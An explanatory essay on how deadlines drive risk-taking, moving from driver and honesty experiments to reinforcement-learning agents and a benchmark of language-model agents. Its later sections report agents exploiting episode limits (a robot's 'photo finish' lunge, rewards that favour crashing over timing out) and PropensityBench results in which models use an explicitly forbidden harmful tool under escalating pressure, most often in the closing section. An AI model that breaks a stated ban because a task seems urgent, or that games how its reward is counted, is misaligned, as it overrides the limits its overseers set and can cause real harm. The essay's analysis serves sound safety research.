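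Other simulator studies had similar results. Pawar, Velaga and Mishra (2022), in *Impact of time pressure on acceleration behavior and crossing decision*, found that the likelihood of crossing at a yellow light was 2.73 times as high under low time pressure as under none, and 4.26 times as high under high pressure. If these figures are odds ratios, as is usual in such models, they are close to the Massachusetts results, which work out to about 2.0 and 3.6. Pawar, Khanuja and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling braking behaviour and accident probability of drivers under increasing time pressure conditions*, found that 85 drivers braked more abruptly as the pressure rose. Pawar and Velaga (2022) found that hurried drivers accepted gaps more aggressively at junctions without signals. In the same study, drivers who had slept at least eight hours had a 54.7 percent lower accident risk, so tiredness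 may matter a great deal even among hurried drivers.

Few of the people in these experiments drive for a living. *Driving against the clock* (Hussain and Alhajyaseen, 2025) is a simulator experiment that did include taxi drivers. According to Alhajyaseen (2024), the researchers recruited 55 of them and 55 non-professionals. Professionals might handle time pressure better because they are used to it, but they might also have learned to speed. Earlier research cited in *A study on young male drivers’ performance and cognitive shifts* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that taxi drivers increased their speed more than other drivers did.

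The Massachusetts drive lasted about 15 minutes, whereas a courier may face twenty deadlines a day for months. A single session can't show whether a courier would settle down over that time or get used to risks that at first seemed alarming.

### How much time rushing saves

Huang and colleagues tested 32 men aged 20 to 28 on a real road, a 7.1-kilometer circuit with ten traffic lights around a Chinese university campus. The men drove it normally on one day and then, usually the next day, competed for five 500-yuan prizes that went to the fastest drivers. In the second drive they accelerated and braked more often. They saved time between lights but almost none within 50 meters of a light, where reaching a red signal sooner mostly means waiting longer.

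Before the experiment, Huang and colleagues surveyed 99 young men, including the 32 drivers, and about 78 percent believed that aggressive driving saved time on both kinds of stretch. A driver who overestimates the time saved will take risks that aren't worth it even by the driver's own standards. After seeing the results, 72.7 percent of the men accepted that aggressive driving made little difference near traffic lights and said they were willing to change how they drove. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the men then drove differently.

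The fast drive always came second, so familiarity with the circuit could explain part of the gain. The prize also went to the five fastest drivers, not to everyone who beat a fixed time, so no driver could know when he was going fast enough.

### Seminary students who were late

Haste can also harm people when someone in a hurry fails to stop for a person in trouble. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied this with 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk in one building and then walked to another to record it. On the way, he passed an accomplice of the researchers slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

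Before the students left, an assistant had varied how rushed they were. He told some that it would be a few minutes before anyone was ready for them, and others that the next assistant was ready now. To the most hurried group he said, "Oh, you're late. They were expecting you a few minutes ago." Stopping counted as help, and so did telling someone about the man after arriving.

| What the assistant told the student | Share who helped | Number who helped |
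|---|---|---|
| There were a few minutes to spare | 63 percent | 5 of 8 |
| The next assistant was ready | 45 percent | 10 of 22 |
| The student was late | 10 percent | 1 of 10 |

Darley and Batson give only the percentages and totals, and these head counts are the ones that match them. The middle group was so large because of an error in random assignment. The famous 10 percent figure represents one student out of ten, and two more helpers would have raised it to 30 percent. The overall effect of hurry was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to measure its size precisely.

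Some students were going to give a talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler stops to help an injured man, and the rest were going to talk about careers. Fifty-three percent of the first group helped, compared with 29 percent of the second. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 40 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Writers still often cite it as evidence that thinking about the parable made no difference.

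Nobody's pay depended on arriving on time, so the students faced time pressure without a cutoff payoff. They hurried because somebody was waiting for them, and Darley and Batson suggest that those who walked on were torn between two people who needed them rather than simply callous.

They also tried to find out whether the students had noticed the man's distress. In interviews afterward, almost all mentioned him as possibly needing help. Some said they hadn't realized this as they passed, which looks like a mistake made in a hurry. Others seemed anxious when they arrived, as if they had understood and decided not to stop. Interviews are weak evidence here, because a student who chose to leave a sick man in a doorway would be more comfortable remembering not having realized the man was ill.

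### One word short of the goal

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, separated the effect of a cutoff from the effect of haste more cleanly. They had 154 undergraduates play seven rounds of a word game, with one minute per round to make as many words as possible from seven letters. They told one group only to do their best. A second group had a goal of nine words a round, which only about one person in ten had reached in a pilot study. The third had the same goal and earned $2 for each round they met it.

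The students then checked their own words with a dictionary and recorded whether they had made nine. They had at least 25 minutes for this, and they believed that nobody could connect their answers to their work. But each student had a unique set of letters in a final extra round, so the researchers could match answers to work without learning anyone's name.

Among students told to do their best, 10.5 percent falsely claimed nine words at least once, compared with 22.7 percent of those given a goal and 30.2 percent of those given a goal and money. The difference between the two goal groups was not significant, so a goal may tempt people to make false claims even when it carries no reward, as the study of retail sales teams also suggested.

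Students made false claims most often when they had made exactly eight valid words. In these near misses, they claimed to have made nine words 15 percent of the time with no goal, 34 percent with a goal, and 48 percent with a goal and money. Schweitzer and colleagues advise managers to be especially watchful when employees are close to a goal or a deadline.

This resembles the theory's prediction that haste is worth most when the cutoff is barely out of reach. But that prediction holds because haste can make up only a small shortfall, and a false claim can cover one of any size. A student with three words could have claimed nine, taken the same $2 and run the same negligible risk of being caught, so money alone can't explain why the lies clustered at eight. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that people find a small lie easier to excuse and that narrowly missing a goal hurts more than missing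 it by a lot. A late courier could feel both pressures on top of the financial incentive.

Careless counting could also lead a student with eight words to claim nine, because a single mistake is enough. But careless students should understate their results about as often as they overstate them. The two mistakes were about equally common in the group without a goal, but overstatements were significantly more common in both groups with a goal, which carelessness doesn't explain. Some students may still have deceived themselves rather than the researchers, for instance by accepting a doubtful ninth word.

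Most students told the truth, even with money at stake and no apparent chance of being caught. They checked their work without time pressure, so haste can't have caused the lies some told, and more time to reflect would presumably not have prevented them.

### Whether haste itself makes people dishonest

Some psychologists have argued that haste makes people dishonest even when there is no cutoff to meet. In *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) had students roll a die under a cup with a small hole in the top, so that only they could see the number. The students stood to earn ten shekels (about $2.50) for each point they reported. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but honest reports of a fair die should average 3.5.

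In the simpler of two experiments, each student rolled a die once and had either eight seconds or unlimited time to report the result. Among the 72 students analyzed, reports averaged 4.38 with the limit and 3.42 without it. In the other experiment, also with 72 students, each student rolled three times but was supposed to report the first roll. Reports averaged 4.56 with a 20-second limit and 3.87 with none. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to take the money, and that they need time to overcome it.

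They also checked whether hurried students might have misread the die or forgotten the number. They gave 26 other students the same time limits and paid them for reporting the number correctly. All but one did, so honest error is an unlikely explanation for the high reports.

Foerster, Pfister and colleagues soon challenged the conclusion in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)* (2013), arguing that the honest answer comes first and that lying takes longer. Shalvi and colleagues replied in *Honesty requires time* (2013) that the results were hard to compare because this study had used an eight-sided die, repeated decisions and the same people in both conditions. They conceded that the immediate response may be honest in some settings.

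In a much larger test, Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020), in *Does Honesty Require Time?*, repeated the single-roll experiment with 428 people and found no increase in cheating under time pressure. Because they had tested people in large groups, unlike the original researchers, they ran it again with 297 people in small groups and again found no increase. The correlations between time pressure and cheating were 0.05 and 0.03, where zero means no relationship. The first test's results were about 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as under the alternative they tested. For the second test, they were about 10 times as likely.

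These replications deserve much more weight than the original. They had ten times as many participants in total, and Van der Cruyssen and colleagues registered their plans in advance, which limits a researcher's freedom to choose an analysis that gives the result they want. The replications don't settle the wider question of whether lying or honesty comes more naturally. In three experiments, *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022) had people remember strings of letters while reporting die rolls, and concluded that a busier mind makes people more honest. *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* (2026) says the evidence still conflicts. It calls the two positions grace theory, in which honesty is automatic, and will theory, in which honesty takes self-control.

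In the goal experiment, people made false claims even though they were under no time pressure when they lied. In the replications, time pressure alone added almost no false claims. A courier who marks an order as delivered while still on the street is therefore probably responding more to the cutoff than to being rushed.

### Telling choice from error behind the wheel

In driving, chosen risk is harder to distinguish from hurried error because both can produce the same maneuver. A driver who turns left through a five-second gap may have known it was tight and gone anyway, or may have misjudged the oncoming car's speed. Knodler and colleagues regard speed as a conscious choice and split-second decisions, such as whether to pass, as less conscious, but their measurements can't confirm this.

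Rendon-Velez, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on driver performance and physiological activity*, tracked drivers' eyes and asked how much risk they felt. Fifty-four people, mostly men, drove about seven kilometers through a simulated town. They drove first at their own pace and then with a time limit of 80 percent of their earlier time, though never less than seven minutes and 20 seconds. A clock on the dashboard showed the time, and every 15 seconds a recorded passenger complained about being late.

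Average speed rose from about 28 to 33 miles an hour. The smallest gap drivers left behind the car in front fell from 4.1 seconds to 1.0. They rated how risky the drive felt at 53 out of 100, up from 23, which suggests that many knew they were driving more dangerously.

While following another car, hurried drivers spent 67 percent of the time looking near the center of the road, up from 58 percent when relaxed. This could be the narrowed attention that leads someone to miss a pedestrian at the curb, but it may also be sensible, since a driver one second behind another car needs to watch it closely. Haste didn't simply make the drivers inattentive, because before junctions they started looking to the sides earlier than they had when relaxed. They braked earlier if there was crossing traffic and later if there wasn't. They also wandered more within their lane, which gained them nothing and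 was more likely a loss of control at higher speed than a choice.

The relaxed drive always came first because the researchers needed its time to set the time limit. Practice probably explains little of the increase in speed, since an earlier training drive on nearly the same route took 552 seconds and the relaxed drive took 548, compared with 463 for the hurried drive.

Researchers would have to vary the reward and the shortage of time separately to find out which one drivers were responding to. Knodler and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study that partly did this. Six drivers first imagined being late for a doctor's appointment, then drove with a timer and payments of up to $4 for meeting target times. They drove faster than a control group, but there was no detectable difference between the two methods. With only six drivers, the study could have missed even a large difference.

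A better experiment would randomly assign drivers to four groups, giving them either a tight or a generous time limit and either paying them for meeting it or not. An eye tracker could record whether each driver looked at a pedestrian before failing to give way. Failing to look would suggest a mistake made in a hurry, while looking and then driving on would point more toward a deliberate risk, although people sometimes look straight at a hazard without noticing it.

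## Learning agents rewarded for finishing sooner

Anyone can calculate how much risk a learning program's objective makes worthwhile, because the objective is a set of numbers that somebody wrote down. When experimenters study drivers, they have to infer how much risk a driver was willing to take from the driver's speed and gaze.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward after each one and changes its policy to collect more in total. Many such programs keep a running estimate of the total reward that follows from each action in each situation. At first the estimates are uninformative, so the program acts more or less at random. As they improve, it chooses the actions with the highest estimates but still occasionally tries a random one in case it is better. Researchers call these random tries exploration and one full attempt at the task an episode.

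### The price a step cost puts on risk

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, uses the example of an agent moving around a grid four squares wide and three high, starting in the bottom left corner. The top right square is a winning exit worth 1, and the square just below it is a losing exit worth −1. A wall fills the second square of the middle row. Each move goes the intended way 80 percent of the time and slips sideways the other 20 percent. If the agent hits a wall, it stays where it is. Every step subtracts a fixed amount from its reward.

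The choice is clearest from the third square of the bottom row. A shortcut goes straight up, past the losing exit, and reaches the winning one in three moves if nothing goes wrong. The safe route goes back through the start and around the wall, which takes at least seven. Solving the equations for both routes gives these averages:

| Route | Steps taken | Chance of ending in the losing exit |
|---|---|---|
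| Shortcut | 4.1 | 12.2 percent |
| Safe route | 8.4 | 2.6 percent |

Losing scores 2 points less than winning, so the shortcut's extra 9.6 percent risk of losing lowers the average score by about 0.19 points. The shortcut saves 4.3 steps, so it becomes the better choice once the penalty for those steps exceeds 0.19 points in total, or 0.0448 per step.

The textbook's standard step penalty is 0.04, just below that point. Hahsler, in *MDP*, solved the same grid in code with this penalty and found that starting on the safe route was worth 0.651 and trying the shortcut 0.633. If a designer raised the penalty to 0.05, the best policy from this square would change to one almost five times as likely to end in the losing exit, though the designer might expect only a slightly faster agent.

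As the step cost keeps rising, the best policy changes several more times.

| Cost per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.0221 | Takes no risk. Beside the losing exit, it heads directly away, even into a wall |
| Above 0.0448 | Takes the shortcut from the third square of the bottom row |
| Above 0.0850 | Takes a shortest route to the winning exit from every square |
| Above 0.4526 | Goes straight into the losing exit from the bottom right corner |
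| Above 0.7311 | Sets off from the start along the route that passes the losing exit |
| Above 1.6497 | Heads for the nearest exit from every square, even if it is the losing one |

Russell and Norvig print only some of these thresholds. Recalculating the printed ones confirms 0.0221 and 0.0850, but gives 0.4526 instead of 0.4278 and 1.6497 instead of 1.6284. These corrections don't change the pattern.

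The change at 0.7311 has a different cause from the earlier ones. Both routes from the start need five moves to reach the winning exit, so neither is a shortcut. The riskier one becomes better because a slip into the losing exit ends the episode early, and losing now reduces the agent's total reward less than carrying on would. At the highest step penalties, the best policy is to head straight for the losing exit, which is four moves from the start, rather than the winning exit, which is five.

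A deadline can make an agent take the shortcut even when there is no penalty per step. Russell and Norvig put the agent on the third square of the bottom row and note that with three moves left, it has to go straight up to have any chance of winning. With 100 moves left, it has time to go the long way around. With no step penalty and no deadline, the best policy from that square never ends in the losing exit. With three moves left, the best policy wins 51 percent of the time and loses 8 percent. *Exact Solution Methods* (2022), another textbook chapter, compares this to basketball, where a shot from half court is generally a poor idea unless only a couple of seconds remain.

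### How discounting turns delay into danger

A discount factor gives an agent a different reason to take risks. Gao (2021) explains in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* that a factor of 0.9 can represent a 10 percent chance, at every step, that the agent never reaches the next one. Delay then counts as a danger in itself, so it becomes worth accepting some real danger to finish sooner.

Suppose a shortcut takes $n$ steps and the safe method takes $k$ steps more. Both earn $V$ if they succeed, but the shortcut fails with probability $q$ and then earns nothing. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the shortcut is the better choice when

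$$(1 - q)\,\gamma^n V > \gamma^{n+k} V, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < 1 - \gamma^k.$$

With a discount factor of 0.95 and eight steps saved, the limit is $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$, so the objective favors the shortcut whenever its chance of ruin is below about 34 percent. With a factor of 0.99, the limit is about 8 percent.

The reward $V$ cancels out, so doubling it would not make this agent more careful. If the agent instead receives a penalty of $c$ per step, with no discounting, the limit on acceptable risk is roughly $ck/V$, so doubling $V$ halves it.

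A penalty for failure restrains a discounting agent, though it may have to be very large. If the penalty is $F$ times the reward for success, and comes at the same moment the reward would have, the limit becomes $(1 - \gamma^k)/(1 + F)$. In the example above, a penalty equal to the reward lowers the limit from 34 to 17 percent. Lowering it to 0.1 percent would take a penalty about 336 times the reward.

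The time eight steps take depends on how often the program acts. Eight steps might be a long detour on a grid, but a driving program that acts ten times a second takes them in 0.8 seconds. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a paper on automated driving, uses a factor of 0.99 with steps of a tenth of a second, so a one-second delay reduces a reward's value by about 10 percent. A designer who changes the length of a step without adjusting the factor changes how much risk is worth taking to save a second.

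### Learning to walk along a cliff

These calculations describe the best policy for a program that has finished learning. A program that is still exploring makes random moves, which may make the fastest route unsafe.

The standard demonstration is cliff walking, from *Q-learning*, a section of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The agent has to cross a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and all the squares between those corners are a cliff. Each step earns a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff. The agent chooses a random action 10 percent of the time throughout training.

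Sutton and Barto compared two learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Each keeps an estimate, $Q(s, a)$, of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ on square $s$. After a move that earns reward $r$ and leads to a new square $s'$, the program shifts its estimate toward a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s', a) \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a').$$

Q-learning uses the value of the best action on the next square, while Sarsa uses the value of $a'$, the action the program actually takes there, which is sometimes random.

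Q-learning learned the route along the edge and occasionally fell off. Sarsa learned a longer route, well away from the cliff, and collected more reward per episode during training. The edge route earned less because of the falls. A random move can go in any of four directions, so each step along the edge has a 2.5 percent chance of going over. In the usual version of the grid the cliff is ten squares long, so more than one crossing in five along the edge would include a fall. The risk adds an average penalty of 2.5 points to each step, on top of the usual 1. Walking one row farther back adds only two steps to the trip, and the agent then has to make two wrong moves to fall.

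Sarsa's estimates include the penalty for these falls because it learns from the random moves as well as the chosen ones. *On-Policy Learning* makes the general point that the values Sarsa computes depend on how the program explores. Q-learning's estimates assume that the next move will be the best one, and for an agent that never slips, the route along the edge is the best one. If the designer gradually reduced the random moves to zero, both methods would end up taking that route.

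The falls combine the two routes to harm in an unusual way. The agent never estimated that stepping off the cliff was the best move, so each fall looks like an error. But the step penalty is the agent's only reason to walk where an error is so harmful. Without that penalty or discounting, the edge route would have no advantage over a wide detour.

Q-learning leaves out only the slips that come from its own exploration. If wind sometimes blew the agent sideways during training, the falls would lower its estimates for the edge squares too, and it would learn to stay away from the edge when the risk outweighed the steps saved. The danger is greater for a program that trains in a simulator without wind and then works outdoors, because its training gives it no reason to leave a margin.

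### What an agent does when it can see the clock

Step costs and discounting affect every step, whereas an episode time limit matters most near the end. Its effect also depends on whether the agent can observe how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues trained agents with and without this information.

Without information about the time remaining, an agent can't distinguish a moment with plenty of time left from an otherwise identical one with almost none, so it can't predict when an episode will end. It has to give both moments the same estimate of future reward, although the true values may be very different. This problem, called state aliasing, makes training unstable and produces poor policies.

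One test used a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points, where each move took away one point and the episode ended after three steps. The agent without a clock always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time, and so lost points for nothing. The agent with a clock stayed put whenever both goals were out of reach, so in this case knowing the deadline prevented pointless hurry.

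The result was different in Queue of Cars, where the agent can wait behind slow traffic or overtake. Without a clock, the agent could only learn a fixed mix of waiting and overtaking for each position in the queue, and that mix varied with the random seed used in training. With a clock, it learned to choose based on both its position and the time left.

In one example, an agent is one slot from the exit and only the deadline varies. With one step left, overtaking gives an 80 percent chance of getting out in time and waiting gives 50 percent. With two steps left, the agent does better to wait once and overtake only if the queue hasn't moved, which succeeds 90 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for overtaking at once. With more time, the best policy is to keep waiting until the last step. Each extra step halves the chance of a collision, from 10 percent with one step left to 5 percent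 with two and 2.5 percent with three.

A collision penalty would have to be larger than 3, which is three times the reward for reaching the exit, to make waiting the better choice on that last step. With a smaller penalty, the agent would still dash for the exit, though the dash would be worth less.

The Last Moment problem is simpler and more worrying. The agent begins in a state where it can stay for no reward or jump to a second state for a reward of 1. The second state is a trap with a penalty of 1 at every step from then on. An agent with a clock can learn to wait until the final step and then jump, collecting the reward just before the episode ends and avoiding the penalties. An agent without a clock does best by never jumping. A courier company sets up a similar payoff when it counts a delivery as finished at the door and ignores what happens to the rider's health afterward.

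Pardo and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for hopping forward. The version that could observe the time remaining learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which they call a "photo finish". This gained some distance, and the fall that followed didn't reduce its reward because the episode was over.

Hiding the clock doesn't reliably fix the problem. It removes the final jump from the Last Moment problem, but in Queue of Cars the agent could still learn to overtake when it had ample time to wait. For limits that exist only so that trainers can restart the agent, Pardo and colleagues instead recommend partial-episode bootstrapping. When the limit cuts an episode short, the program adds its own estimate of the reward it would have collected afterward. Falling then lowers the robot's total reward, because a robot on the ground can't earn much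 later. A robot trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours.

This fix suits only artificial limits, because a task that really does end at a fixed time has no later reward to estimate.

### How many crashes a driving reward would accept

Toy problems are designed to show the trade-off between time and safety clearly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for similar trade-offs in published research. They collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for automated driving and examined ten closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare three trips: one where the car reaches its destination, one where it crashes halfway, and one where it never leaves its parking space.

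Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. This can happen when a car earns reward for progress before it crashes and the collision penalty is too small to cancel that reward.

For the other two, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored better. If $p$ is the share of trips that must succeed for driving and parking to score the same, the condition is

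$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1 - p)\,G(\text{crash}),$$

where $G$ is the total reward for a trip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful 10-kilometer trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns −90 and staying parked earns nothing. Then $p$ is 0.9. Nine complete trips and half of a tenth add up to 95 kilometers for each crash, so any car that crashed less often than that would score better by driving.

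Knox and colleagues compared the crash rates that the nine published reward functions would allow with a rough estimate of the rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the strictest function would have allowed crashes about 2,000 times as often as those drivers have them. The researchers agreed that one of the nine, which came from research on a racing video game, shouldn't have to meet road standards.

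The figures describe the rewards, and the trained cars may have crashed much less often than those rewards allowed. A program usually earns more reward by driving well than by crashing, so it has an incentive to avoid crashes even when driving badly would still score higher than staying parked. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Because they compared driving with not driving, their results don't measure the value of saving a minute.

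One practical argument for lenient penalties is that an untrained program crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a very large penalty, it may learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but instead of keeping the penalty lenient, they suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

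Few readers of these papers could have spotted the problem. Working out how a reward function trades time against harm requires the rewards, the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end an episode, and only one of the ten papers reported all of these thoroughly. Eight papers described how their rewards were designed, and in all eight the rewards were adjusted by trial and error until the program drove acceptably. Trial and error catches behavior that looks bad in testing, but it can easily miss a willingness to take risks that shows only when the car is late or the road is unfamiliar.

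### Recent rewards for cars and drones

The papers in that audit are now at least five years old, and newer reward functions vary widely. *Beyond Policy Support* scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car hits something or strays more than half a meter off the drivable area, it gets −5 for the whole stretch, regardless of progress, and no credit for anything that might have followed. Progress just before a crash therefore earns nothing, which partly fixes the fault that made seven of the nine reward functions score a crash above staying parked.

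*Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward of 0.5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 3.5 for a collision. With these two terms alone, a crash scores worse than staying put, but driving scores better on average than staying put until the chance of a crash reaches one in eight. The simulator adds other rewards, which could raise or lower that threshold.

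A drone project from May 2026 comes closest to the hard deadlines in the rest of this subject. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a flight can end in four ways:

| How the flight ends | Reward |
|---|---|
| The drone reaches the goal | 2.0 |
| It leaves the permitted area | 0.16 |
| It crashes | 0.08 |
| It is still flying after 40 seconds | −1.0 |

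A drone that runs out of time scores 1.08 less than one that crashes. If careful flight has a probability $s$ of reaching the goal in time and otherwise runs out of time, it scores $3s - 1$ on average. Crashing at once scores more than this whenever $s$ is below 0.36, and leaving the area scores slightly more than crashing. A drone that is far enough behind schedule therefore scores best by failing quickly, as the agent in the grid does when the penalty per step is high.

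Two details make this less alarming. The drone also collects rewards during the flight, which could outweigh the difference. And training counts a crash as soon as the drone comes within 1.25 meters of an obstacle, so a "crash" may not involve an impact. Still, it would be dangerous for a drone to learn to end late flights by approaching obstacles. A timeout penalty smaller than the crash penalty would remove the incentive.

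Sometimes the time term stands for a real harm. *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management* (2026) multiplies the main reward for each delivery by the share of the patient's time that is left and by a weight for urgency. It subtracts a penalty for collisions, and the drones share another penalty if a patient's timer runs out before the supplies arrive. Most of the loss from delay therefore builds up gradually, with a sudden further loss if the timer runs out. It is difficult to choose a crash penalty that reflects the danger to people on the ground as accurately as the timer reflects the danger to the patient.

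### The missing experiment on deadlines

Time limits are common in this field. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists timeouts among the standard reward terms for efficiency. Yet few experiments, if any, change only the deadline and count collisions. Recent studies have mostly varied the penalties for harm or the reward for progress.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) removed the collision penalty. Its own method uses a model that interprets images and text to help judge how safe a scene is. This method had the fewest severe collisions of those tested, although two others drove as far or farther. A program can therefore learn some caution from other parts of its reward. But the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of time pressure, because it didn't change the reward for progress along the road.

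*MindDrive* (2025) varied which events it penalized, choosing among collisions, running red lights, ignoring stop signs and leaving the route. Adding the penalty for leaving the route improved the balance between decisiveness and caution. A study of deadlines would need to count these violations, but *MindDrive* did not vary the time allowed.

*Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) varied the weight on progress separately from the weight on safety. The task was to regain control of a skidding car and avoid a collision, and the program succeeded in 81.8 percent of attempts at the normal settings. Raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the success rate, apparently because the car became too cautious to recover. Halving the progress weight from 0.2 to 0.1 also lowered it. The car has to keep moving to get out of danger in an emergency like this,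 so rewarding progress less made it less safe. The result suggests that rewarding speed doesn't always cause harm, but a skid lasting a few seconds is very different from a delivery that is running late.

In most of these simulators, researchers could easily change the time limit alone. They could train the same program under several limits, with the same collision penalty, and record how much time remained at each crash. They would need to count crashes per kilometer as well as per trip, since a shorter limit also leaves less time to crash. If the effect resembles the one in Queue of Cars, collisions should cluster in the last few steps of trips that the program could still barely finish on time.

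## Tests of language-model agents told that time is short

The programs that learned to drive, fly and cross grids hurried because training rewarded them for it. A language-model agent usually gets its deadline after training, as a sentence in the prompt, the text that tells it what to do. It normally loses nothing by finishing a test late, so in the driver's calculation the loss for lateness, $L$, would be zero, and hurrying would never benefit the agent.

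Telling an agent that time is short could still change what it does. One possible reason is that developers train models on tasks that reward finishing, such as writing code that passes a set of tests, and an agent may keep trying to finish by any means even when no reward is on offer. Models also learn from human writing, in which people who are late often cut corners, so an urgent prompt may make a model more likely to do the same. The agent may also treat the deadline as permission to put off the usual procedure, since an urgent message from a manager sometimes does give that permission.

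These explanations lead to different predictions. If habit is the cause, agents should take shortcuts whenever the approved method can't finish the job, with or without a deadline. If they are imitating people, the tone of a message should matter more than the number of minutes in it. If they treat a deadline as permission to take a shortcut, clearly banning it should stop them.

### A safe tool that never works

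*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed results on time pressure. It tested twelve models in 979 simulated workplace scenarios covering computer security, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy themselves. In each scenario, the agent has a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one that would cause serious harm. The agent's instructions name the harmful tool, forbid its use and describe the damage it would cause. Both tools are simulated, so nothing harmful happens outside the test.

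Every correct attempt to use the safe tool returns an error and an explanation that the underlying system, not the agent, caused the failure. The agent can try again, give up or use the harmful tool, which completes the task and ends the test.

If the agent doesn't use the harmful tool, it receives up to twelve increasingly intense messages. The early ones come from automated systems and the last ones from senior executives or board members. The agent has up to twelve turns before the first message and up to twelve more after each one, for a maximum of 156. If the agent gives up, the next message comes sooner.

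Sehwag and colleagues wrote a separate series of messages for each of six kinds of pressure: time, financial losses, scarce computing resources, offers of more power, threats to the agent's survival and weaker oversight. The time messages combine five elements, each with its own scale.

| Element of the time messages | Mildest level used | Most intense level used |
|---|---|---|
| Time left | More than 6 months | Less than 60 minutes |
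| Operational loss from delay | Less than 5 percent | More than 95 percent |
| Urgency | Ordinary | 50 times ordinary |
| Resources offered for the task | 105 percent of normal | More than 2,000 percent of normal |
| Longest gap between progress checks | 1 month | 1 second |

An agent that gives in after the final message may therefore be responding to the hour remaining, the threatened loss of nearly everything, or the sender's rank, and the results can't show which.

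A model's score is the percentage of scenarios in which it used the harmful tool at any point. The average score was 18.6 percent before any pressure message and 46.9 percent by the end of the series.

| Model | Before any pressure | After all messages, average of six pressures | After all messages, time pressure only | Average of six pressures, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
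| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 16.9 | 59.3 |
| Alibaba Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 22.9 | 20.1 | 48.5 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 50.8 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 61.4 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 55.4 | 53.1 | 61.9 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 66.5 | 67.3 | 83.7 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 68.0 | 67.1 | 74.6 |
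| Alibaba Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 68.6 | 80.0 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 80.2 | 78.6 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Average | 18.6 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 64.2 |

The models differed widely. Gemini 2.0 Flash looked about as safe as Claude Sonnet 4 before the messages began, but its final score was more than six times as high. General ability correlated only weakly with misuse (about 0.10).

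In *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025), giving the harmful tool a harmless name raised the average score from 46.9 to 64.2 percent, although the agent still received the same warning about what the tool did. For example, "use_fake_data" became "use_synthetic_data". The score for o4-mini almost quadrupled. Some models seem to have avoided alarming words more reliably than the harm those words described.

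Few of the agents can have misunderstood the ban, since when Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, more than 99 percent of their answers were no. An agent might still take an urgent demand from an executive as overriding the ban. When agents explained their misuse, they most often said that the task had to be completed, and many also cited the pressure, but these stated reasons may not be what caused the misuse.

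### How much of the rise comes from time

Time pressure alone led to misuse in 46.4 percent of scenarios. Averages for the six pressures ranged from 42.8 percent for offers of power to 49.0 percent for financial losses. Time was the most effective pressure on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by less than one percentage point in each case.

A deadline, a bribe and a promise of weaker oversight all had nearly the same effect, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Much of the effect probably comes from what the six series had in common: a broken tool, a working alternative and increasingly senior people demanding a result.

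The scoring also inflates the apparent effect of pressure. A single use of the harmful tool counts against an agent permanently, and the agent has had one round to use it before the messages begin and thirteen by the end. An agent with the same 5 percent chance of using the tool in every round, however intense the messages, would score 5 percent after the first round and 49 percent after the thirteenth. Twelve neutral reminders, with no deadline or threat, would have shown how much repetition contributes.

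But repetition at a constant rate can't explain all of the rise. For six of the twelve models, more misuse followed the first message than occurred in the whole round before it. About 35 percent of a typical model's misuse came before any message, 23 percent came after the first, and only 1.4 percent came after the last and most intense one. The decline is partly because easily swayed agents had already failed by then.

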